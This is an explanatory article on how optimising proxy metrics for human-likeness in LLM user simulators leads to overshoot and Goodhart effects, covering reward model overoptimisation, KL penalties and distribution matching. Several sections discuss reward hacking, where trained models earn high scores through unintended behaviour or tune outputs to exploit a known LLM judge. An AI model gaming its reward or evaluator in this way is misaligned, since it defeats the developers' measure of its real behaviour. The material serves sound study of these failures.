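# Goodhart's law in simulated conversation: how optimising a proxy metric can make dialogue less human

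## Simulated conversation, proxy measures and the human standard

A user simulator is a model that produces the human side of a conversation, usually to test or train another AI system. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. Many also work from a persona, a short description of the job, tastes and habits of the person to play. For example, a persona might be "I am a teacher. I have two cats." A volunteer playing this persona might mention the job once, while grumbling about marking, but a simulator might begin every turn with "As a teacher, I...". Hardly anyone talks that way, yet the simulator would score higher than the volunteer on a measure of how easily a search program can match the conversation to its persona. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase to illustrate a persona that has become too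 explicit.

That measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. The goal here is human-likeness, which cannot be measured directly from a transcript. Developers therefore choose something they can compute, then train or select simulators to increase it.

### What user simulators are for

Researchers have worked on user simulators since the mid-1990s, according to *PSI-Bench* (2026), because real conversations are expensive and hard to collect. Early simulators followed hand-written rules and an agenda of things to ask for. LLMs made it possible to simulate almost any speaker from a paragraph of instructions.

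Simulated users are commonly used for testing. An airline or retailer, for example, can run its chatbot through many conversations with a simulated customer to check that it keeps to company policy before real customers use it. Developers also use simulated users to train assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant by having it converse with a simulator, having other models grade the conversation, and adjusting the assistant towards higher grades. The simulator determines what sort of user the assistant meets during training, so an unrealistic simulator prepares the assistant for behaviour that real users do not show.

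Other simulators imitate particular groups. *PSI-Bench* concerns simulated patients with depression, with whom novice counsellors can practise. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) uses simulated patients to look for risks in a chatbot that helps people decide about antidepressants. *KnowSim* (2026) lists a growing body of work on simulated students, some of which aims to reproduce students' mistakes. Social scientists have tried LLMs as survey respondents and, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) mentions, as participants in economic experiments.

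### How developers make them

In *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the task as modelling a probability distribution, P(u | C, Ψ), where u is the speaker's next utterance, C is the conversation so far, and Ψ is any information about the speaker available to the simulator, such as a persona. There are three main ways to get a model to do this.

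The cheapest way to simulate a user is prompting, which needs no human data. The developer takes an existing LLM, usually one built to be a helpful assistant, and instructs it to play a user. One of the prompts that Suh and colleagues test includes the instruction "avoid being too detailed in your responses".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further to reproduce given examples. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) apply it to the human turns in logs of people talking to ChatGPT. Their model learns to produce the user's next message, rather than the assistant's reply, from a one-line summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far. It also learns when to stop, because each training conversation ends with a special marker.

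Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to copy. The simulator generates a conversation, some procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. The designer has to supply the reward, and a proxy used as the reward becomes the target of training. A developer who writes a dozen prompts and keeps the one with the best score is also optimising that score, though choosing among a dozen prompts is much less likely to cause problems than running many thousands of training steps.

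### Six proxies and one conversation

This invented exchange uses the teacher with two cats again. A chat partner writes, "I'm off to the coast on Saturday, can't wait." The human volunteer answers, "jealous!! i'll be marking all weekend". The partner asks whether it is exams, and the volunteer replies, "just practice tests. send pics of the sea". For the same two replies, the simulator produces "As a teacher, I think the coast sounds wonderful, but I will be marking essays this weekend" and "Yes, as a teacher, I have many exams to mark, and my two cats will keep me company."

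Persona mention, the open statement of a persona's traits in dialogue, gives the clearest result. The volunteer states no trait outright, though the marking is a strong hint. The simulator openly mentions the job twice and the cats once in two turns, so it ranks first on a count of mentions.

One sentence entails another if the second follows from the first. Natural language inference (NLI) models label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and Bao and colleagues score these labels for consecutive turns as 1, 0.5 and 0. Neither speaker's reply follows from the news about the coast, so both would get about 0.5 for that exchange. The reply "You are going to the coast on Saturday" would get 1 because it follows logically, even though it adds nothing. If replies are compared with the persona instead of the previous turn, the simulator scores higher, because "as a teacher,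 I have many exams to mark" entails "I am a teacher", while "i'll be marking all weekend" only makes it likely.

Consistency can mean that speakers don't contradict themselves, and neither speaker does in this short exchange. It can also mean that a speaker has a recognisable style, which a program can test by predicting whether two passages come from the same speaker. The simulator's repeated opening makes that prediction easy.

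A language model gives each next word a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability, or likelihood, of a whole reply. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is nearer zero when the model predicted the text better. A word with probability one half contributes −0.69, and a word with probability one in a hundred contributes −4.6. An LLM trained to write like an assistant would probably predict the simulator's tidy sentences better than "jealous!!" and so score them higher, though a model trained on text messages might not.

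Likelihood has a second use, which is easy to confuse with the first. Naous and colleagues measure how much probability the simulator assigns to messages that real people wrote. They report this as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), where lower is better. A simulator cannot improve its perplexity by generating predictable messages, because the score is calculated on the messages people wrote.

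An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score text, either for evaluation or as a training reward. Ni and colleagues describe the usual protocol, which is to fix the qualities to be scored and the scale, show the judge some worked examples, and have it give reasons before the score. A judge asked to rate how well the speaker stays in character would likely score the simulator higher, while one asked whether a real person could have typed the text would probably favour the volunteer. Ni and colleagues also warn that the phrasing of the prompt and the judge model's biases affect the scores.

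The last of the six proxies is a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real human conversation from simulated conversation. Its estimate of how likely a text is to be human can serve as a score, which would presumably favour the volunteer. Naous and colleagues use a commercial detector of AI-written text in a similar way, on passages of 50 to 200 tokens so that it has enough text to be reliable. This proxy is the closest of the six to the actual goal, but it still responds to whatever distinguishes its two sets of training text, which could be as superficial as typos or length.

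### Human-likeness belongs to many conversations

A real teacher could have written either of the simulator's replies. People do sometimes say "as a teacher", for instance when giving an opinion on schools. The phrase is odd only because of how often and in what circumstances the simulator uses it, which readers can't judge from a single reply.

The standard of comparison is therefore the human distribution, meaning the range of things people say in a given context and how often they say each one. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MirrorBench* that a message that sounds natural in open-ended chat may be unrealistic from someone who is looking up a fact. Nobody can observe the whole human distribution, so researchers estimate it from a human reference corpus, a collection of real human conversations that they compare with simulated ones. The corpus limits how accurate the estimate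 can be. For example, conversations between paid volunteers acting out personas are a doubtful guide to how customers complain.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) object on these grounds to the common practice of showing a judge one dialogue at a time and asking whether it seems realistic. Every dialogue might seem realistic while the set as a whole does not, for example because all the simulated users are cheerful. Their framework compares frequencies across two sets of dialogues on eight dimensions, including explicit mentions of personal facts such as age or occupation.

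Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, put the comparison in mathematical form. They have an LLM describe how the user behaves in each conversation, sort the descriptions into clusters of similar behaviour, and work out what share of real conversations (P) and of simulated ones (Q) falls into each cluster. A simulator can then miss in two ways. It can do things that people rarely do, or it can leave out things that people commonly do. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, registers both, depending on which distribution comes first:

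KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

The sum runs over the clusters c, and the result is zero when the distributions are identical. KL(P‖Q) grows mainly when the simulator omits common human behaviour, whereas KL(Q‖P) grows mainly when it does things that people seldom do. Suppose people mention their job in 10% of conversations and a simulator does so in 50%. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.37 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.51. If the simulator mentions the job every time, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because the simulator gives zero probability to the 90% of conversations in which people don't mention it. Mehri and colleagues avoid infinite values by adding a small amount to every cluster before comparing the distributions.

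A count of persona mentions has no such reference point. It is a one-sided score, so more always counts as better. A two-sided score is best at the human level and worsens when a simulator goes above or below it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures what share of the information needed for a task comes from the user, and gives a simulator 100 points when its share equals that of real users and fewer when it volunteers either more or less. Similarly, Hathidara and colleagues score vocabulary by subtracting the human average from the simulator's figure and dividing by the human standard deviation, so that zero means a match. Both methods can miss differences in how much behaviour varies. If people average one mention of their job per conversation, some making none and others four, a simulator that makes exactly one every time matches their average but not their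 variation.

### Human-like is not the same as good

Real users often lack many of the qualities that make a pleasant conversational partner. Naous and colleagues describe assistants as trained to give exhaustive, well-structured answers without grammatical errors, whereas people put limited effort into typing and reveal what they want bit by bit. An assistant prompted to play a user keeps the habits it learned in training. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines this carry-over and defines a list of traits to study it, including polite, patient, structured, complete and fluent.

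Fluency is perhaps the easiest proxy to mistake for human-likeness, because machine text used to be clumsy. Text from current models tends to stand out for being too polished. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customer-service users, describes a "too clean" problem, in which the typos, fillers and unfinished sentences of real customers are often missing. Pleasantness is similarly misleading. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), real customers say things like "This is ridiculous", while simulated ones volunteer all the relevant details at the start and put up with the agent's errors. This makes the simulated customers less useful for testing, since vague and impatient customers are a large part of what makes the job hard.

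A simulator should not aim for rudeness or bad spelling, since one that misspelled every second word would be as far from the human distribution as one that never misspelled any. Designers of some products, such as tutors or companion chatbots, may reasonably want something kinder and clearer than the average person. A score that rewards good conversation may suit those products well, but it causes problems when it is used to measure human-likeness.

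### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the general form of this problem, comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found what looked like a stable statistical relationship between the British money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding to argue that it could rely on interest rates instead of direct controls on lending. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes this largely to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates and so increased the measured money supply. He also noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

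Goodhart stated the law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Goodhart (2006) still used that wording three decades later, in an article on the European Central Bank. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, which drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin from the year before.

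Goodhart's sentence fits simulated conversation more exactly than Strathern's, though Strathern's is easier to remember. The regularity here is that ordinary dialogues that score well on a proxy also tend to be more human. For example, a speaker whose replies never touch on the persona is probably a poor rendering of it. Training applies the pressure Goodhart describes, and it can produce kinds of dialogue that were not in the sample used to check the regularity.

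In machine learning, over-optimisation means raising a proxy past the point where what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Reward hacking means earning a high training reward through behaviour the designers did not want. For example, a simulator might open every turn with its job because the reward counts mentions of it. Goodhart made an observation about central banks rather than proved a theorem, and his phrase "will tend to" allows for proxies that stay reliable under considerable pressure.

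## Why maximising a score moves dialogue away from the human range

Optimising a proxy for human-likeness can go wrong in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is a measurement failure, in which the proxy tracks the goal at ordinary values but not at extreme ones. For example, an LLM judge might rate ordinary chat sensibly but give top marks to a strange reply unlike anything in its training data, a problem that a better judge would fix.

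Optimisation can also move dialogue away from the human range through overshoot, even when the measurement is perfect. The goal is a particular frequency, but a one-sided score, such as a count of persona mentions, keeps rising past that frequency, so a more accurate counter would not help. Most of the theory of Goodhart's law concerns measurement failure because it assumes a goal, such as helpfulness, where more is always better.

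### Overshoot

Consider the best possible starting point, a simulator that already produces every reply exactly as often as people do. Write p(y) for the probability of reply y in some context. A developer now uses reinforcement learning to raise a reward r(y). Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point, so that training looks for the distribution q that maximises

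E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p)

The first term is the average reward of the simulator's replies. The second is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. A large β keeps q close to p, while a small β lets the reward dominate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add to one. Rearranging the formula gives log p(y) = log q*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z, and substituting this into the KL penalty turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(q‖q*). Since Z does not depend on q, the objective is largest when KL(q‖q*) is zero, which means q equals q*.

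This operation is called exponential tilting. If the rewards of two replies differ by Δ, tilting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(Δ/β). The ratio stays the same only when Δ is zero, so any reward that varies among human replies will move a perfect simulator away from the human distribution. A reward that is equal for all human replies and lower for gibberish will not.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that 20% of human turns are entailment, 70% neutral and 10% contradiction, and that an NLI model labels them all correctly. With the same scores as before (1, 0.5 and 0), the human average is 0.55. The table shows the result of tilting this distribution, with KL(q‖p) in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

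| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average score | KL from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.55 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 30% | 64% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.037 |
| β = 0.25 | 67% | 32% | 1% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 0.25, contradictions have dropped from one turn in ten to about one in 160. People contradict each other when they disagree, misremember or tease. The average score still rises at every step, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

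Under weak pressure, the average score rises by about Var(r)/β and the KL divergence is about Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward across human replies. Halving β therefore roughly doubles the gain in score and quadruples the divergence. At the same β, the divergence is also larger for a score on which people differ widely than for one on which they are nearly uniform. The variance here is 0.0725, which predicts divergences of 0.036 and 0.58 for the two middle rows, close to the exact values.

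With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whatever has the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Checks on individual replies tend to miss it because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, each output of a collapsed model scores well. The penalty term also stays fairly small when the model omits things humans do. In the last row of the table, KL(q‖p) is only 1.61, while the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q), is infinite because the model never produces 80% of human behaviour.

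Real training starts from an imperfect simulator, which a one-sided score can improve for a while. Suppose a simulator contradicts its partner too often, with 10% entailment, 70% neutral and 20% contradiction, for an average score of 0.45. Tilting it with β of about 0.72 produces exactly the human shares of 20%, 70% and 10%. Continuing to β = 0.25 gives about 50%, 48% and 2%, which is 0.25 nats from the human distribution, further than the 0.07 before training. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop. The developer has to know that people average 0.55 and stop training there, whereas with a two-sided score training stops there automatically.

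### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides measurement failures into four kinds, which often occur together. The dialogue examples below are invented.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. A developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the one that an LLM judge rates most human will usually find that it scores lower on a second set of conversations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of the effect when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed. The expected true advantage is the measured advantage multiplied by Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, a prompt that scores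 ten points above average is really about five points better. The winner is still a better choice than the average prompt, but by less than its score suggests.

In extremal Goodhart, which is more dangerous, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In ordinary chat, speakers who pick up on the previous turn probably seem more attentive than those who ignore it. A simulator trained to do this as much as possible might repeat its partner's whole sentence back, which people do so rarely that nobody would have checked the measure on it. A proxy may fail this way because it was only ever an approximation that worked in the familiar range, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge under-reads above the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart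 to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

In causal Goodhart, a developer changes something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. People typing in a hurry make typos and leave out details, so the two go together in a human reference corpus. A script that misspells some of a simulator's words adds typos, but the simulator still supplies every detail in a tidy order. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which raises the scores without teaching the students anything.

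Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a public leaderboard ranks simulators with a known LLM judge, a company selling a simulator can tune it to score well with that judge. Human reference data can be gamed too. Volunteers who earn a bonus for each persona trait they mention may paste in the whole list, and the reference corpus then contains the behaviour it should help to detect.

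Overshoot can happen without noise, unfamiliar conditions, a mistaken cause or a rival. It can be described as extremal Goodhart if the goal is closeness to the human distribution and the human average is the point where the relationship between score and goal reverses. But that description hides a practical difference. Better data can repair a proxy that extrapolates badly, while maximising a one-sided score overshoots even when the score is perfectly accurate.

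### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao and colleagues, who studied instruction-following models rather than user simulators. The proxy was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers with preferences, then trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

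They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The alternative was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The researchers estimated the constants a and b from their data, and the values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, flatten and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

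Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a small one but did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because under their formula for regressional Goodhart it should keep rising with the proxy. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment did not isolate the cause.

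*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same rise and fall by exact calculation, in a model with only five outputs. One of its proxies overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. Tilting towards that proxy initially raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, because good outputs also become more common. Tilting further, to β = 0.05, makes the poor outputs common enough to lower the true reward to 0.40. With best-of-n selection, it reaches 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, well below the starting value.

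Later experiments have confirmed this rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds the pattern consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

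*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows that Goodhart's law also applies to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. At first, both the proxy and gold scores rose for a model trained on medical rubrics and tested on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

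The main revision concerns how much pressure a proxy can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The K part matches the tilting example. For weak pressure the gain there is about √(2K) times the standard deviation of the reward, which is also the upper limit in their theorem. The M part reflects the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about any others, so the optimiser cannot expect to do better than picking the best answer among those 2M. Allowing K to grow faster than log M therefore risks over-optimisation.

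Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Without noise in the preferences, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. It was clearly a better predictor than M or √M, but for the smallest proxy it was statistically indistinguishable from log M. Both formulas imply diminishing returns from extra data. By the square-root formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak gold reward by only about a quarter. The experiments reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of answers and used a model in place of people, so they do not show how a full training run with human preferences would behave.

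All these curves measure answer quality with a gold score, where higher is better. They support the idea that a learned proxy eventually becomes misleading, and a judge of human-likeness is one such proxy. They do not measure overshoot, which would add to any damage they show.

### When optimisation is harmless

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy as unhackable, and so safe whatever the optimiser does, if no change in behaviour can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, since no plan that scores higher on it leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than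 cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

The robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, which gives eight possible plans. When the probabilities of its actions can also vary, as they do for a language model, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all behaviour identically or one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. This gives some support to the idea that picking from a dozen prompts is safer than open-ended training, though a given proxy could still rank those dozen wrongly.

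The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if training would never reach the behaviours on which they disagree. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. The over-optimised simulator in the example above would still meet this definition if the true reward were closeness to the human distribution. However, both definitions assume that the true reward is an average over individual outcomes, and closeness to a distribution is not such an average.

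*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, as with city sizes or financial losses. They are light-tailed if extreme values quickly become rare, as with human height. Suppose the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99. With normally distributed errors, the proxy remains informative even among roughly the top two in a hundred billion candidates. With errors that follow a heavy-tailed power law, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. A developer who keeps the best of fifty prompts is selecting the top 2%, and by the same rule would need a correlation of about 0.9998 to avoid this risk.

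*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to training with a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model and having almost no KL divergence from it. For instance, a simulator might behave normally in all but one conversation in a million, and in that one produce text that the reward model mistakenly scores enormously high. The average reward becomes huge, but the KL divergence stays near zero because almost all conversations are unchanged.

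Evidence on existing reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open models gave to large samples of text and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found only modest gains, from sequences so improbable that using them would require a large KL divergence. A score with a fixed maximum and minimum, such as an entailment score or a rating out of ten, also rules out the catastrophic case, although the example in the table used a bounded score and still overshot.

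These safety results assume that the error is independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate this assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, raising the proxy still raises the goal, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call this case benign because the proxy becomes steadily less informative at high values but does no harm. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, so lighter tails are not always safer.

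For user simulators, the error in a score probably depends on how human the reply is. A judge built from an assistant model may overrate polished, well-organised replies, which are also the least human ones. Theorems that assume the two are independent therefore provide little reassurance.

### What a KL penalty protects

In practice, the KL penalty measures distance from the model that training started with, rather than from real people as in the overshoot example. If that model is an assistant prompted to play a user, the penalty preserves the assistant's thoroughness and politeness along with its grammar. If it is a model fine-tuned on human turns, the penalty preserves more human-like behaviour.

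*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against an automatic checker that makes mistakes, states that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. It can guarantee that the policy rarely exploits the checker only if the original model rarely did so and the permitted divergence is small. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which the penalty did harm. Training without it had been reducing the share of reward hacks among accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty pulled the model back towards its original mixture of good answers and hacks.

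A penalty also doesn't reliably improve the trade-off between distance and quality. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, and a penalised run followed the same curve but didn't go as far. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings, but a recent test is consistent with it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to please an LLM judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger gold-standard judge, was similar at every setting.

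Stopping early can still help. In the example that began with too many contradictions, the right β gave a perfect result. But finding that β required knowing the human average, and a developer who knows the average can aim for it directly.

### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a score

Distribution matching trains a model to produce texts with chosen features at specified frequencies. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, distinguish pointwise requirements, which apply to every text, from distributional requirements, which apply to the collection. "Every text must be about sport" is pointwise, and "half the texts must mention a female character" is distributional. No single text can meet or break a distributional requirement, so a reward that scores texts one at a time cannot express it.

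Their method looks for the distribution that meets all the requirements while staying as close as possible, in KL terms, to the original model a(x). With a single measured feature φ(x), the answer has a familiar form:

p(x) = a(x) exp(λ φ(x)) / Z

This is the tilting formula again, with λ in place of 1/β. In reward maximisation, the developer sets β to control the optimisation pressure, and the frequencies follow from it. Here the developer fixes the frequency and a computer solves for λ. If the over-contradicting simulator must average 0.55 on the entailment score, λ is log 4, or about 1.39, which gives the human shares exactly. A simulator that already averages 0.55 gets λ = 0 and doesn't change, and one that averages more gets a negative λ, which lowers its score.

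To find λ, the procedure draws a large sample from the original model, weights each text by exp(λ φ(x)), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of φ reaches its target value. Generating new texts is harder, because the formula gives the relative probability of any two texts but no direct way to sample from the target distribution. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second model to approximate that distribution. They generate texts, weight each by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the model that generated it, and raise the second model's probability for texts it currently generates too rarely.

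Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, point out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a form of distribution matching, since it moves the model towards the tilted distribution q*. But nobody chose q* to describe how people talk, because it is a by-product of the reward and of β, which has no obvious interpretation. Korbak and colleagues also find that explicit distribution matching suffers from the same noisy training signal as ordinary reinforcement learning, and that subtracting a baseline from the reward, a standard remedy, makes explicit matching more stable and better at meeting the requirements.

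The direction of the divergence also matters. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(q‖q*), which tends to concentrate the model on a few likely behaviours. Reversing the order favours covering all of them, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which deals with mathematical reasoning, notes that this requires samples from the target, which are usually unavailable. User simulation is unusual in having such samples, in the form of a human reference corpus. Korbak, Perez and Buckley observe that ordinary training on examples minimises the divergence from the distribution of the examples to that of the model, so supervised fine-tuning on human turns already uses the reversed order. It is the simplest kind of distribution matching, but it also reproduces any peculiarities of the people in the corpus.

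Developers can also combine the two approaches by maximising a reward while protecting variety where it matters. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that a plain KL constraint can hold back improvement, and proposes constraining only the mix of correct answers, so the model is free to abandon wrong ones. On mathematics problems this worked better than a plain constraint of similar strength. A developer could use the same idea for a simulator if they could separate replies that people give from replies that no person would give. Training should keep the proportions of the first kind and remove the second. Adversarial training with a discriminator goes further by changing the reward as the simulator changes, so a habit is no longer rewarded once it becomes too common.

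Matching can only target features that somebody has thought to measure. A target for the average number of job mentions, like a two-sided score based on an average, doesn't constrain how much that number varies between conversations. Adding targets for the share of conversations with no mention, one mention and several mentions would constrain it, but estimating each new target requires enough human data. The method doesn't push unlisted features towards their human values, and they tend to stay where they were because it favours staying close to the original model.

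## Early dialogue systems trained for likely replies, good deals and more questions

Between 2016 and 2020, dialogue researchers optimised several proxy metrics so hard that the dialogue became obviously worse. Most of their systems were chatbots rather than user simulators, and the models were tiny by current standards. But each system had a computable target, such as the probability of a reply or the value of a negotiated deal.

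### The most probable text

A language model only supplies probabilities for the next token, so a developer also needs a decoding procedure to turn them into text. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several promising partial texts, extends them in parallel and returns the most probable one it finds. Greedy decoding and beam search both treat log-probability as a score to maximise, and neither requires further training.

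Holtzman, Buys and colleagues compared these procedures in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), using GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 762 million parameters. They gave the model the openings of 5,000 web documents and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. The table gives the perplexity of the resulting text and the share of continuations that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times. Perplexity here is measured on the generated text, so a low value means predictable output rather than a good model.

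| Source of text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to an average probability of about two-thirds per token, compared with about one in twelve for human text. When GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Such loops persist because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Widening the search doesn't help: with 64 or more partial texts, the output ended immediately after the opening, and *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) lists many earlier studies in which wider beams gave worse results.

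Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. There is also a statistical reason, which would apply even to a perfect model. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51, while a typical sequence has about 60 heads and a log-probability of about −67. Nobody expects to see 100 heads, because there are far more typical sequences. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes a similar pattern in human text, where a word's negative log-probability tends to be close to its expected value at that point.

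In dialogue, the most probable reply is often bland. Suppose people answer a question with "I don't know" 2% of the time, and otherwise with one of thousands of specific replies, none used more than 0.1% of the time. A system that always picks the most likely reply will answer "I don't know" every time, even if it estimates those frequencies exactly. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, describe this tendency in the chatbots of the time and attribute it to how common such replies are and how many contexts they fit.

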